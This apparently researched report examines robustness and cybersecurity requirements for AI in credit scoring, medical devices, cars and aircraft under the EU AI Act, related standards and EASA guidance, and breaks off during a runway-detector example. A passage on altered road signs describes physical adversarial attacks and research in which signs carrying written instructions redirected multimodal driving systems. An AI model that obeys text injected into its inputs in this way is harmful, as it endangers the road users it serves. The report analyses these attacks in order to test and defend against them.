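### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

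Article 15 sets out the duties in five paragraphs. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. A scan reader that works well when a hospital buys it but badly after two years of updates could therefore break the rule. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

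Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It doesn't mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness that the provider tested. (The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.) A hospital can therefore expect some statement about robustness, but the provider chooses the test.

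Paragraph 4, which covers random problems, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. Fog, a failed pixel and a missing field in a loan application all fit this description. The provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so adding a second sensor or slowing a car after an alarm can count towards compliance.

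Paragraph 4 also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. For example, a credit model might wrongly rate self-employed people as poor risks. The bank rejects them and never finds out who would have repaid, so the model's new training data contains hardly any self-employed borrowers whose repayments could correct the mistake.

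Paragraph 5 requires a system to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against adversarial examples, manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

The EU AI Act treats adversarial robustness as part of "cybersecurity" and uses "robustness" mostly to mean resistance to problems that arise by chance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to connect these legal terms with those used in machine-learning research. Under the Act's definitions, a supplier could truthfully claim "robustness under Article 15" after testing only noise and blur. A buyer worried about attacks would also need the evidence required under Article 15(5), which covers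 cybersecurity.

Someone who puts tape on a stop sign to fool cars is clearly a third party. But paragraph 5 may not cover a loan applicant who adjusts the answers on a form until the score rises, because the applicant is allowed to use the form. Paragraph 4 might, since it mentions problems that arise from a system's interaction with people.

None of the five paragraphs of Article 15 sets a numerical limit. The article leaves the provider to define all seven parts of a checkable requirement, from the operating domain to the threshold. An authority that considers a detection rate of 97 per cent in rain too low would therefore have to argue that the rate isn't "appropriate".

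### How the Act applies to each sector

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, and Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. Article 15 applies directly to high-risk systems in products covered by Section A. Each sector's own law governs the products covered by Section B.

The dates and some of these rules changed in July 2026, when the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the National Law Review, this regulation entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The position is now as follows:

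| System | Place in the Act | Does Article 15 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Detection of financial fraud | Exception to the credit-scoring entry | No |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Annex I, Section B | No, but the Commission must take it into account in new vehicle rules |
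| Aircraft | Annex I, Section B | No, but the Commission must take it into account in new aviation rules |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The European Parliament and Council blame the delay partly on late standards.

**Banks.** The exception for fraud detection means that the Act's paragraph on attackers doesn't apply to fraud models, even though people try to fool them every day. Whether a bank defends its model against thieves who adjust payments until the score drops therefore depends on banking rules and the bank's own interests. Providers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor.

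**Medical devices.** An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. The amendments narrow the meaning of "safety component". Software that only makes a scanner more convenient to use no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone's health.

Medical devices nearly moved from Section A to Section B. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026) warned that, under an amendment then before the European Parliament, they would keep the "high-risk" label but lose most of the duties that come with it. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, describes the same change as a single, simpler route to compliance. It reports that the Council, which represents the member states, successfully opposed the move. The final text moves only machinery to Section B.

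The rules for medical devices could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law and other Section A laws already give equivalent protection, so that parts of the Act, including Article 15, needn't apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing points to a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI. A Council working party was due to discuss that text on 7 May 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

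For cars and aircraft, the Act works mainly through instructions to the Commission. When the Commission writes new vehicle or aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements into account, including Article 15. The amendments add this instruction to seven more articles of the EU's aviation law. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has already proposed detailed guidance. But "take into account" is a weak duty. The European Parliament and Council expect sector laws to include matching requirements "in due course", without a deadline. The duty is firmer for machinery, where the Commission must write the relevant requirements into machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

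### Systems that are already on sale

If a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting Article 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

This rule could discourage improvements. Suppose a company starts selling a scan reader in July 2028 and discovers a year later that the product misses tumours in noisy images. Retraining the model might count as a significant change, and the company would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements. It could avoid them by leaving the model alone, although device law might still require it to fix the fault.

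The amendments also repeat a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its official declaration of conformity covers those essential requirements. The rule matters little for three of our four sectors, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment. A supplier of credit-scoring software might be able to use it.

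### The missing robustness standard

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

The planned standard for robustness was prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a European draft). An early entry in the *AI trustworthiness framework* project of DIN, Germany's standards institute, describes its contents as "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular sectors or applications. "Horizontal" requirements apply to all sectors, so a bank and a hospital would have adapted the same general rules.

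That plan has changed. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on standards, now gives the title of prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency". DIN still uses the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary of the document also describes transparency. Two new projects, which DIN lists as Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, started on 4 August 2026. According to StandICT.eu, Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector. DIN lists a title and a working group for Part 5 but no summary, so it is too early to say what the robustness standard will require.

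According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to deliver the AI Act's standards by the end of 2026. These allow them to publish a draft directly after a successful vote. A project that began in August 2026 is still very unlikely to meet that target. Article 15 applies to credit scoring 16 months after the project's start and to medical devices two years after it, and companies need a finished standard well before those dates to plan their tests.

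### The draft on attacks

The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is further along. It covers the attacks listed in Article 15(5). On 7 May 2026 it went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, so its text may still change. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027.

Under the draft, a provider would first describe the system's circumstances and identify its vulnerabilities and the relevant threats. It would then choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack. The clauses on adversarial testing cover how to choose relevant attacks, how to design the tests and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Another clause covers acceptance criteria. These provisions cover much of the threat model that a tester needs.

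CEN-CENELEC promise objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but the draft also relies on judgement. If a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible because proofs are infeasible for many large networks, but the assessor has to understand the technique well enough to reject a poor justification.

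The draft defines an adversarial example narrowly, as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical input. This leaves out many of the crude methods that real attackers use, such as covering a stop sign with a bag. The draft also uses a broader term, "model evasion", for any attack that changes the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. Providers should test against this broader category, because the narrow definition would let them test only changes of a few grey levels.

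### Spain's interim guide

While companies wait, they can consult a non-binding guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. It grew out of a trial in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. The guide, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), dated 10 December, names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, but less than eight months later robustness had become a separate project.

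AESIA's guide uses the same four properties as ISO/IEC 24029-2 (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) and adds reliability. The ISO/IEC definitions were written for neural networks, but AESIA also applies stability to decision trees and other models, which is useful for banks. The guide also recommends that a system be able to stop safely when nobody can guarantee its robustness.

In one worked example, software detects false reports. Rejecting a genuine report is the more serious error, because nobody would deal with it properly. To test the software, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5 per cent of the words in each, and checks how the results vary.

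A small company could run this test in a day, but it covers only random changes. In a report of 200 words, 5 per cent is ten words, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose which ten to change. The test tries a tiny fraction of these, so it could miss the few words that matter, which someone filing a false report can look for. A person should also check a sample of the altered reports, because changing "stolen" to "borrowed" may change the right answer.

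### Can a general standard be tested?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards leave too much for providers to decide. As of November 2025, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 was the only international robustness standard that Europe had adopted, and they describe it as highly generic. They doubt that another general document could explain how to find and test the important disturbances in every setting. Without more detail, two providers of similar scan-reading systems could choose quite different tests and both claim to comply. In its request for standards, the Commission recognises that some sectors may need separate specifications.

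Under one proposal, general standards would define shared terms and principles, and sector standards would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A public collection of methods and benchmarks, which providers could add to, would keep the advice current. This would help, for example, a hospital supplier that doesn't know which scanner faults to simulate. But providers have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to review the additions.

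The Commission's Joint Research Centre has argued for a small set of general requirements instead. This is more practical because the standards bodies are already late with the general documents, and writing separate ones for scanners, credit models and other products would take many more experts. Companies that supply several sectors would also have to follow several sets of rules, which might contradict each other.

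A general standard can be testable without containing sector-specific numbers, so the two sides are closer than they seem. It could require every provider to state the perturbation set, metric, threshold and confidence level, derive them from a possible harm, and fix them before testing. An assessor could then check whether the provider had done this and whether the system had passed. Judging whether the threshold is strict enough would still take knowledge of the sector, which a sector standard could supply later. The amended Act moves in this direction by requiring the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the Act and their product laws together.

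### A voluntary alternative

The best-known general framework in the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards institute NIST, is voluntary. It includes robustness, according to Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. Following it doesn't create a presumption that a product complies with European law. A buyer can make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract, but the contract would need its own thresholds. Providers in Europe can use the vocabulary in NIST's separate guidance on attacks to describe the tests that prEN 18282 would require.

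## What is required of cars?

The main safety documents for cars divide failures by cause, so a carmaker has to know why a detector might fail before it can tell which document applies.

| Cause of the failure | Document | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in hardware or software | ISO 26262 | A memory error changes one of the detector's parameters |
| Poor performance with nothing broken | ISO 21448 | The detector misses a person in fog |
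| Either of these, in a part that uses AI | ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | The training data contains too few foggy pictures |
| An attacker | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 | Someone installs altered software in the car |

ISO 26262 covers both random hardware faults and systematic ones, such as programming mistakes. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to the parts of a car that use AI. It also covers some parts that ISO 21448 doesn't, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies these standards to software that estimates a battery's charge, recommends first deciding which parts of the system ISO 26262 can handle without changes.

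The ISO documents are voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 is binding in the countries that apply it. It has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. Under the regulation, a manufacturer must have an approved system for managing cyber risks and must assess the risks to each type of vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering work involved in such an assessment.

### One foggy picture and one altered sign

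A foggy picture normally falls under ISO 21448, which calls fog a "triggering condition" if it exposes a weakness in the detector. If the weakness comes from the training data, ISO/PAS 8800 also applies. But if the picture is grey because moisture has damaged the camera's electronics, the cause is a hardware fault, which falls under ISO 26262.

Whether ISO 21448 covers an altered road sign depends on why the sign was altered, though a car's camera may record the same picture either way. The standard applies if a teenager covers a stop sign in stickers without thinking about cars, because the damage is an ordinary road condition. Putting tape on the sign to fool cars is an attack, and ISO 21448 leaves security threats to other standards.

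Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. Someone who puts tape on a road sign never touches a component, so a manufacturer might argue that the attack is outside the rule. The safer reading includes it, because the tape misleads the camera and its software. One method in ISO/SAE 21434 rates how easy an attack is by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it takes. An attack with crude tape would rate as easy on nearly all five.

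A manufacturer should therefore have both its safety team and its security team test altered road signs, because if each assumes the other is responsible, neither might test them. The safety team can test ordinary damage, such as rust and graffiti, at the rates found on real roads. The security team can search for the worst pattern an attacker could stick on a sign.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

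ISO issued this document in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which it can publish faster than a full standard. The document sets no pass/fail thresholds. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because the uses of AI in cars vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The manufacturer must construct an assurance argument for each project.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, lists many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. The team first defines the inputs the AI system will receive and the safety requirements it has to meet, then refines these into more detailed requirements. Each detailed requirement must trace back to an original requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of poor performance. The team must also justify why the refined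 requirements are sufficient. Failures in operation are another source of requirements, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

If the component meets a requirement for only some inputs, the team must report this to the engineers responsible for the rest of the car. For example, if a detector works in light fog but not in thick fog, those engineers could limit the car's speed in thick fog.

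ISO/PAS 8800 has a subsection on choosing metrics and thresholds, and an optional annex of typical metrics, but the threshold values have to come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component. The paper argues that existing standards don't provide that conversion for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found the same gap between hazards and component requirements.

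The team must look for gaps in the data that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and specify how to prevent or reduce them. For verification, it must test the AI component alone, where possible, and as part of the complete system. Every component test needs pass/fail criteria. The tests must cover the stated range of inputs, especially at its limits, and the team also needs evidence that the system has no unintended behaviour.

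In the August 2024 draft, techniques for making a model more robust appear in an optional annex. They include robust training, data augmentation and ways to handle distribution shift. No heading in the published table of contents mentions attacks.

ISO has marked ISO PAS 8800 "to be revised". On 16 March 2026 it abandoned its first planned successor, a second specification on general requirements. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) on definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) on general requirements. Later parts may give more detailed requirements for machine learning. Work on the standard is only starting, so manufacturers will depend on the 2024 text for some time. Work on a technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), began on 2 June 2026, and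 the report may add more examples.

### A stop-sign detector on paper

Hawkins, a co-author of AMLAS, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera component that detects stop signs. His example starts with the number of signs a car is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles. The team uses the number of signs on such a journey to calculate the highest acceptable probability of missing any one sign. It then factors in the car's speed, braking and frame rate to set the requirement that the component must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

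Converting a requirement on signs into one on frames loses information. If a car spends equal time near each of 20 signs, a detector that finds 19 of them in every frame and never detects the twentieth succeeds in 95 per cent of frames. A car that passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles could miss five of them and still meet the frame requirement. The team should keep the limit on missed signs as a separate requirement.

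The requirement on false alarms is badly worded. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this would allow false alarms in 99 frames out of 100. Hawkins presumably means that the component should report no sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames. That could still mean a false alarm about every ten seconds, as with the runtime monitor discussed earlier, so the car would have to check several frames or another source of information before it brakes.

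Third, the detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one. Hawkins combines all three requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score rises when the component finds more signs, raises fewer false alarms and draws boxes that overlap more with the true ones.

Box overlap is a poor measure of position here. A typical stop sign is about 75 centimetres wide, so a box that is 1.2 metres too far to the side wouldn't touch it. But moving a sign from 80 metres away to 81.2 metres makes it look only about 1.5 per cent smaller, so the overlap score would barely change. Hawkins requires the team to calculate distances from the video and show that the score's limit also satisfies the position requirement, which should reveal the problem.

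The component has to reach 0.90 under these conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10 per cent, 50 per cent |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The data must include every viable combination for every type of sign. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, an average of about 1,200 per type. That is less than one image per combination for a typical sign, even before the team sets aside a fifth of the images for internal testing. Some combinations won't be viable, but the dataset would still have very few images of each viable one.

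Hawkins adds synthetic images because the dataset has too few images of heavy rain. He uses simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and randomly checks the results. The earlier finding that performance in artificial fog is a poor guide to performance in real fog suggests the team also needs real foggy images for the final test.

People who didn't develop the model create the verification data. They add pictures at the limits of each range and pictures of combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. One model's score stayed above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

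The team has to convert that level into real fog. Under the simple formula discussed earlier, 0.5 means an even mixture of the original picture and grey. In uniform fog, the share of an object's own contrast that reaches the camera is roughly:

> e^(−3 × distance ÷ visibility)

When visibility is 100 metres, a sign 20 metres away has a haze level of about 0.45, which is within the tested range, but a sign 80 metres away has a level of about 0.91, which is far outside it. A haze level of 0.5 at 80 metres corresponds to visibility of about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. The test result therefore supports the 80-metre requirement only in light fog, unless the car slows enough to need less warning.

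### SMIRK, a safety case with working software

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS to build its safety case, which they published in full in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs in a simulator and has never controlled a real car.

SMIRK uses radar to look for objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. At 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which is within the 80-metre detection range in the safety case. A separate monitor rejects objects that don't resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something the network has mistaken for a person.

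The safety case sets these requirements for the learned component:

- It identifies 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
- In 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame.
- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
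- It processes at least ten frames per second.

The five-frame rule is much stricter than it looks. If the detector missed 7 per cent of frames at random, about 4 per cent of sequences would contain two or more misses, so it would fail. To pass, it could miss at most about 3.3 per cent of frames. If misses came in runs that filled all five frames, it could miss at most 1 per cent. The rule therefore gives some protection against the hidden clustering in Hawkins's example.

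To be robust, the network must detect pedestrians in any upright pose and of any size or appearance. Borg and colleagues also examined the results separately for groups of pictures, divided by distance and walking speed for example, because the network could perform well on average but poorly on one group.

SMIRK has a deliberately minimal operating domain, with clear daylight and a simple road. This made a complete safety case achievable, but SMIRK offers little evidence about fog, darkness or attackers. A company could reuse its structure for a production car, but would have to replace nearly all of its data and tests.

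### What UN approval will test

Even a car that follows every ISO standard may need approval before it goes on sale. Many countries outside the United States use UN regulations for this approval. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the text of a regulation for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

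Draft Regulation No. 185 wasn't yet in force in October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, giving them six months to object. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. Otherwise it enters into force on adoption, except in countries that object or choose not to start applying it then.

UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must test it in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that their simulations are credible. They must also record safety data and monitor performance after the cars go on sale.

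These rules require manufacturers to produce evidence but set few fixed tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This suits machine-learning components in one respect, because a manufacturer could train a detector to pass a fixed set of foggy scenes. But relying on the manufacturer's evidence means that the approval authority needs the expertise to question the manufacturer's choice of fog, threshold and sample size.

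The comparison with a human driver is also hard to test. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die in road crashes per 100 million miles driven. Under the sampling rule used earlier, a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its system was no worse. Establishing a separate figure for fog would take even longer, because cars drive few of their miles in fog. Simulation therefore matters a great deal, and an authority should check whether it reproduces failures seen on real roads.

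A parallel global regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the same three kinds of testing and a safety case. Guidance on interpreting both documents was still in draft in mid-2026. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated on 24 March 2026. The AI Act applies to cars only indirectly, through future changes to such rules.

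Driver assistance has different rules because the driver remains responsible. The rule on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, allows for the possibility that a system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to stay in control. The driver is therefore the fallback when fog impairs the camera, although fog also makes it harder for the driver to see.

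### Signs altered to fool a car

The stop-sign stickers mentioned at the start come from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018). The attack succeeded in all the laboratory pictures and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car.

The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and had full access to it. Its input pictures were already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a street scene. The result showed that an attack could still work when distance and angle changed, but not that a production car would miss a stop sign.

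*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., NDSS 2025) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car. But that success didn't carry over to other systems, and overall success rates were much lower than earlier papers had suggested.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems, once they have detected a sign, keep it in memory until the car has passed its position, even if later frames no longer show it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent detection throughout the approach. The research papers had mostly counted an attack's success in individual frames.

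Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90 per cent of frames and the car records 50 frames as it approaches. If the frames were independent and one detection were enough, the attack would hide the sign for the whole approach only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Real frames are not independent, so the true chance would be higher, but the per-frame figure of 90 per cent would still greatly overstate the danger.

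Memory makes fake signs more effective. If a printed pattern causes the system to detect a sign that isn't there in only 5 per cent of frames, the same calculation gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one false detection, and the system may then keep the fake sign in memory. Requiring several detections before the car accepts a sign would reduce this risk, but would also make real signs easier to hide. A security test should therefore report results for both kinds of attack over a complete drive past the sign.

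Newer driving software may be vulnerable to simpler attacks. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) placed signs with written instructions in front of systems built on models that process both pictures and text. The signs changed the system's decision in about 82 per cent of the driving tests. These were research systems, so the same caution applies as with the 2018 stickers.

### Rain, glare and darkness

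Tests of cars that people drive give more direct evidence about ordinary bad conditions. In 2021 the American Automobile Association sprayed water on the windscreens of test cars to imitate moderate to heavy rain. With automatic emergency braking switched on, the cars hit a stationary target in 17 per cent of runs at 25 miles per hour and in 33 per cent at 35 miles per hour. The tests covered only a few models, and spraying the windscreen doesn't reproduce wet roads or the mist behind a lorry.

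Cicchino (2022), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used crash records to compare cars with and without automatic pedestrian braking. The systems reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27 per cent overall, but she found no reduction on dark roads without street lighting. These figures cover the whole system, including its sensors and brakes, so they don't show how much of the problem on dark roads comes from the learned component.

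Reflective strips on clothing help people see a pedestrian but can make a car's detection worse. In 2025 the same institute tested three cars with a dummy crossing the road in the dark, sometimes wearing reflective strips. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84 and 88 per cent of all runs, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in almost every run. With the strips, the Honda didn't slow down at all. Three cars are a small sample, but the Subaru's results show that equipment already on sale could perform better.

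In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and followed four crashes in visibility reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. This first stage, called a preliminary evaluation, can lead to an engineering analysis and then a recall.

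Four crashes can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many miles the cars drove safely in similar conditions. The investigators set out to examine whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. A manufacturer can test this without waiting for crashes by gradually reducing visibility on a track and recording whether the car slows or alerts the driver before its detector starts to miss people.

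## What is required of aircraft?

Aviation has detailed rules for conventional software, but its rules for machine-learning components are still in draft. European and US authorities approve such components case by case, starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

### Abnormal inputs in conventional software

Companies usually develop aircraft software under DO-178C, a 2011 standard known in Europe as ED-12C. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Under the standard, software is robust if it keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions, and developers must test for this at levels A to D.

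If a program is designed for altitudes between −1,000 and 50,000 feet, a robustness test might send it 60,000 feet, no value, or a late value. The tester then checks that the program responds as its requirements specify, for instance by showing a warning flag. Other tests try to make a calculation overflow or put the system into a mode it shouldn't be able to enter.

Such tests work because conventional code treats whole classes of input alike. If the program rejects an altitude of 60,000 feet, an engineer can find the line of code responsible and see that it will also reject 70,000. Camera pictures don't divide into classes like this. Every pixel value in a foggy picture or an adversarial example lies between 0 and 255, so a check on the input's range would accept both.

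DO-178C also requires developers to measure structural coverage, or how much of the code their tests exercise. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, a rule that sounds a warning if the wheels are up and the aircraft is below 500 feet needs at least three tests: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage of a neural network's code. The program for a simple network consists mostly of a loop that multiplies and adds, followed by a line that replaces negative numbers with zero. Almost any picture sends both positive and negative numbers through that line. The same picture would also achieve 100 per cent coverage with a network that has random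 weights and can't recognise anything.

### Learning assurance

The EU agency EASA wants developers to supplement the conventional methods with *learning assurance*, which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. The most detailed finished document is EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under human oversight (Level 2). The guidance isn't binding by itself, but EASA can apply it to an individual certification project.

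Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and the matching tests going up the right. EASA's version is W-shaped because it adds steps for learning. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe them as follows:

1. Engineers set the component's requirements, as in conventional development.
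2. The team collects, labels and checks the data, and divides it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. It chooses the metrics, the candidate models and the training environment.
4. It trains the model and evaluates it on the test set.
5. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and verifies the converted version.
6. An independent check confirms that the data met the requirements and that the team used it correctly.
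7. Engineers verify the requirements on the complete system.

The W shape comes from the two rounds of model tests. The second round is necessary because conversion can change the model's behaviour, for example by rounding its weights.

### What the objectives ask for

Objective DA-02 lists the requirements a developer must write down, including those on safety, information security and operation. The operational requirements must cover monitoring of the operational design domain (ODD) and detection of inputs outside it.

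Objective DA-03 requires the developer to define the parameters of the component's operational design domain (ODD) and trace them to the conditions in which the whole system operates. EASA includes sensor properties among these parameters, such as a camera's brightness and contrast, and blur from vibration. The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's if another part of the system covers the difference. The range of one parameter can also depend on another parameter.

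Later objectives concern stability and robustness:

| Objective | Task | Evidence that EASA proposes |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Choose metrics and acceptable levels for stability and robustness | A documented justification, with perturbations that represent the ODD |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | The effect of changed training data, wrong labels and random starting values |
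| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability across the ODD | Tests with disturbances such as sensor noise, in ordinary and extreme cases |
| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Tests with snow, fog, inputs outside the ODD and adversarial cases |
| IMP-09 | Verify the deployed model's stability | The same kinds of test as for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Verify the deployed model's robustness | Tests with snow, fog and inputs outside the ODD |
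| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained model is complete | Performance results for every pair of ODD parameters, and stability results for the whole ODD |

The objectives set no numerical limits, so the developer proposes its own and EASA has to judge whether they are strict enough. The evidence for the trained model includes adversarial cases, but the evidence for the deployed model does not. Developers should repeat those cases on the deployed model.

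EASA suggests that developers could use mathematical solvers to find adversarial inputs, add them to the data and retrain the model. It also warns that going back to an earlier step can invalidate the test set. It calls formal methods promising, but says they currently seem limited to local evaluations, such as proofs about small changes to one picture.

### A bound on errors in service

Objective LM-04 asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much higher the error rate could be in service than in development. EASA gives a classic formula:

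> gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose d is one million, which is modest for an image network, and n is also one million. With δ = 0.05, the gap could be as large as 0.83, so a model with no errors in training could be wrong 83 per cent of the time in service. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 125 billion pictures.

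EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and points to bounds that depend only on the size of the test set. With 100,000 independent test pictures, a standard such bound guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is less than 0.4 percentage points above the measured one. This guarantee covers only pictures from the same distribution as the test set, not ones that an attacker makes.

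### A runway detector, step by step

Suppose a team builds a camera system that helps a pilot line up with a runway 2,000 metres long. All the numbers in this example are invented. The camera's view is 30 degrees wide and 2,000 pixels across, so each pixel covers 0.015 degrees. A network finds the two ends of the runway in the picture. If the aircraft is to one side of the centre line, the far end appears shifted sideways relative to the near end, and the system uses this shift to calculate how far the aircraft is from the centre line.

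The system requirement is that the calculated offset be accurate to within 3 metres when the aircraft is 1 kilometre from the runway. With the wings level, an offset of 3 metres shifts the far end by:

> 3/1,000 − 3/3,000 = 0.002 radians, or 7.6 pixels

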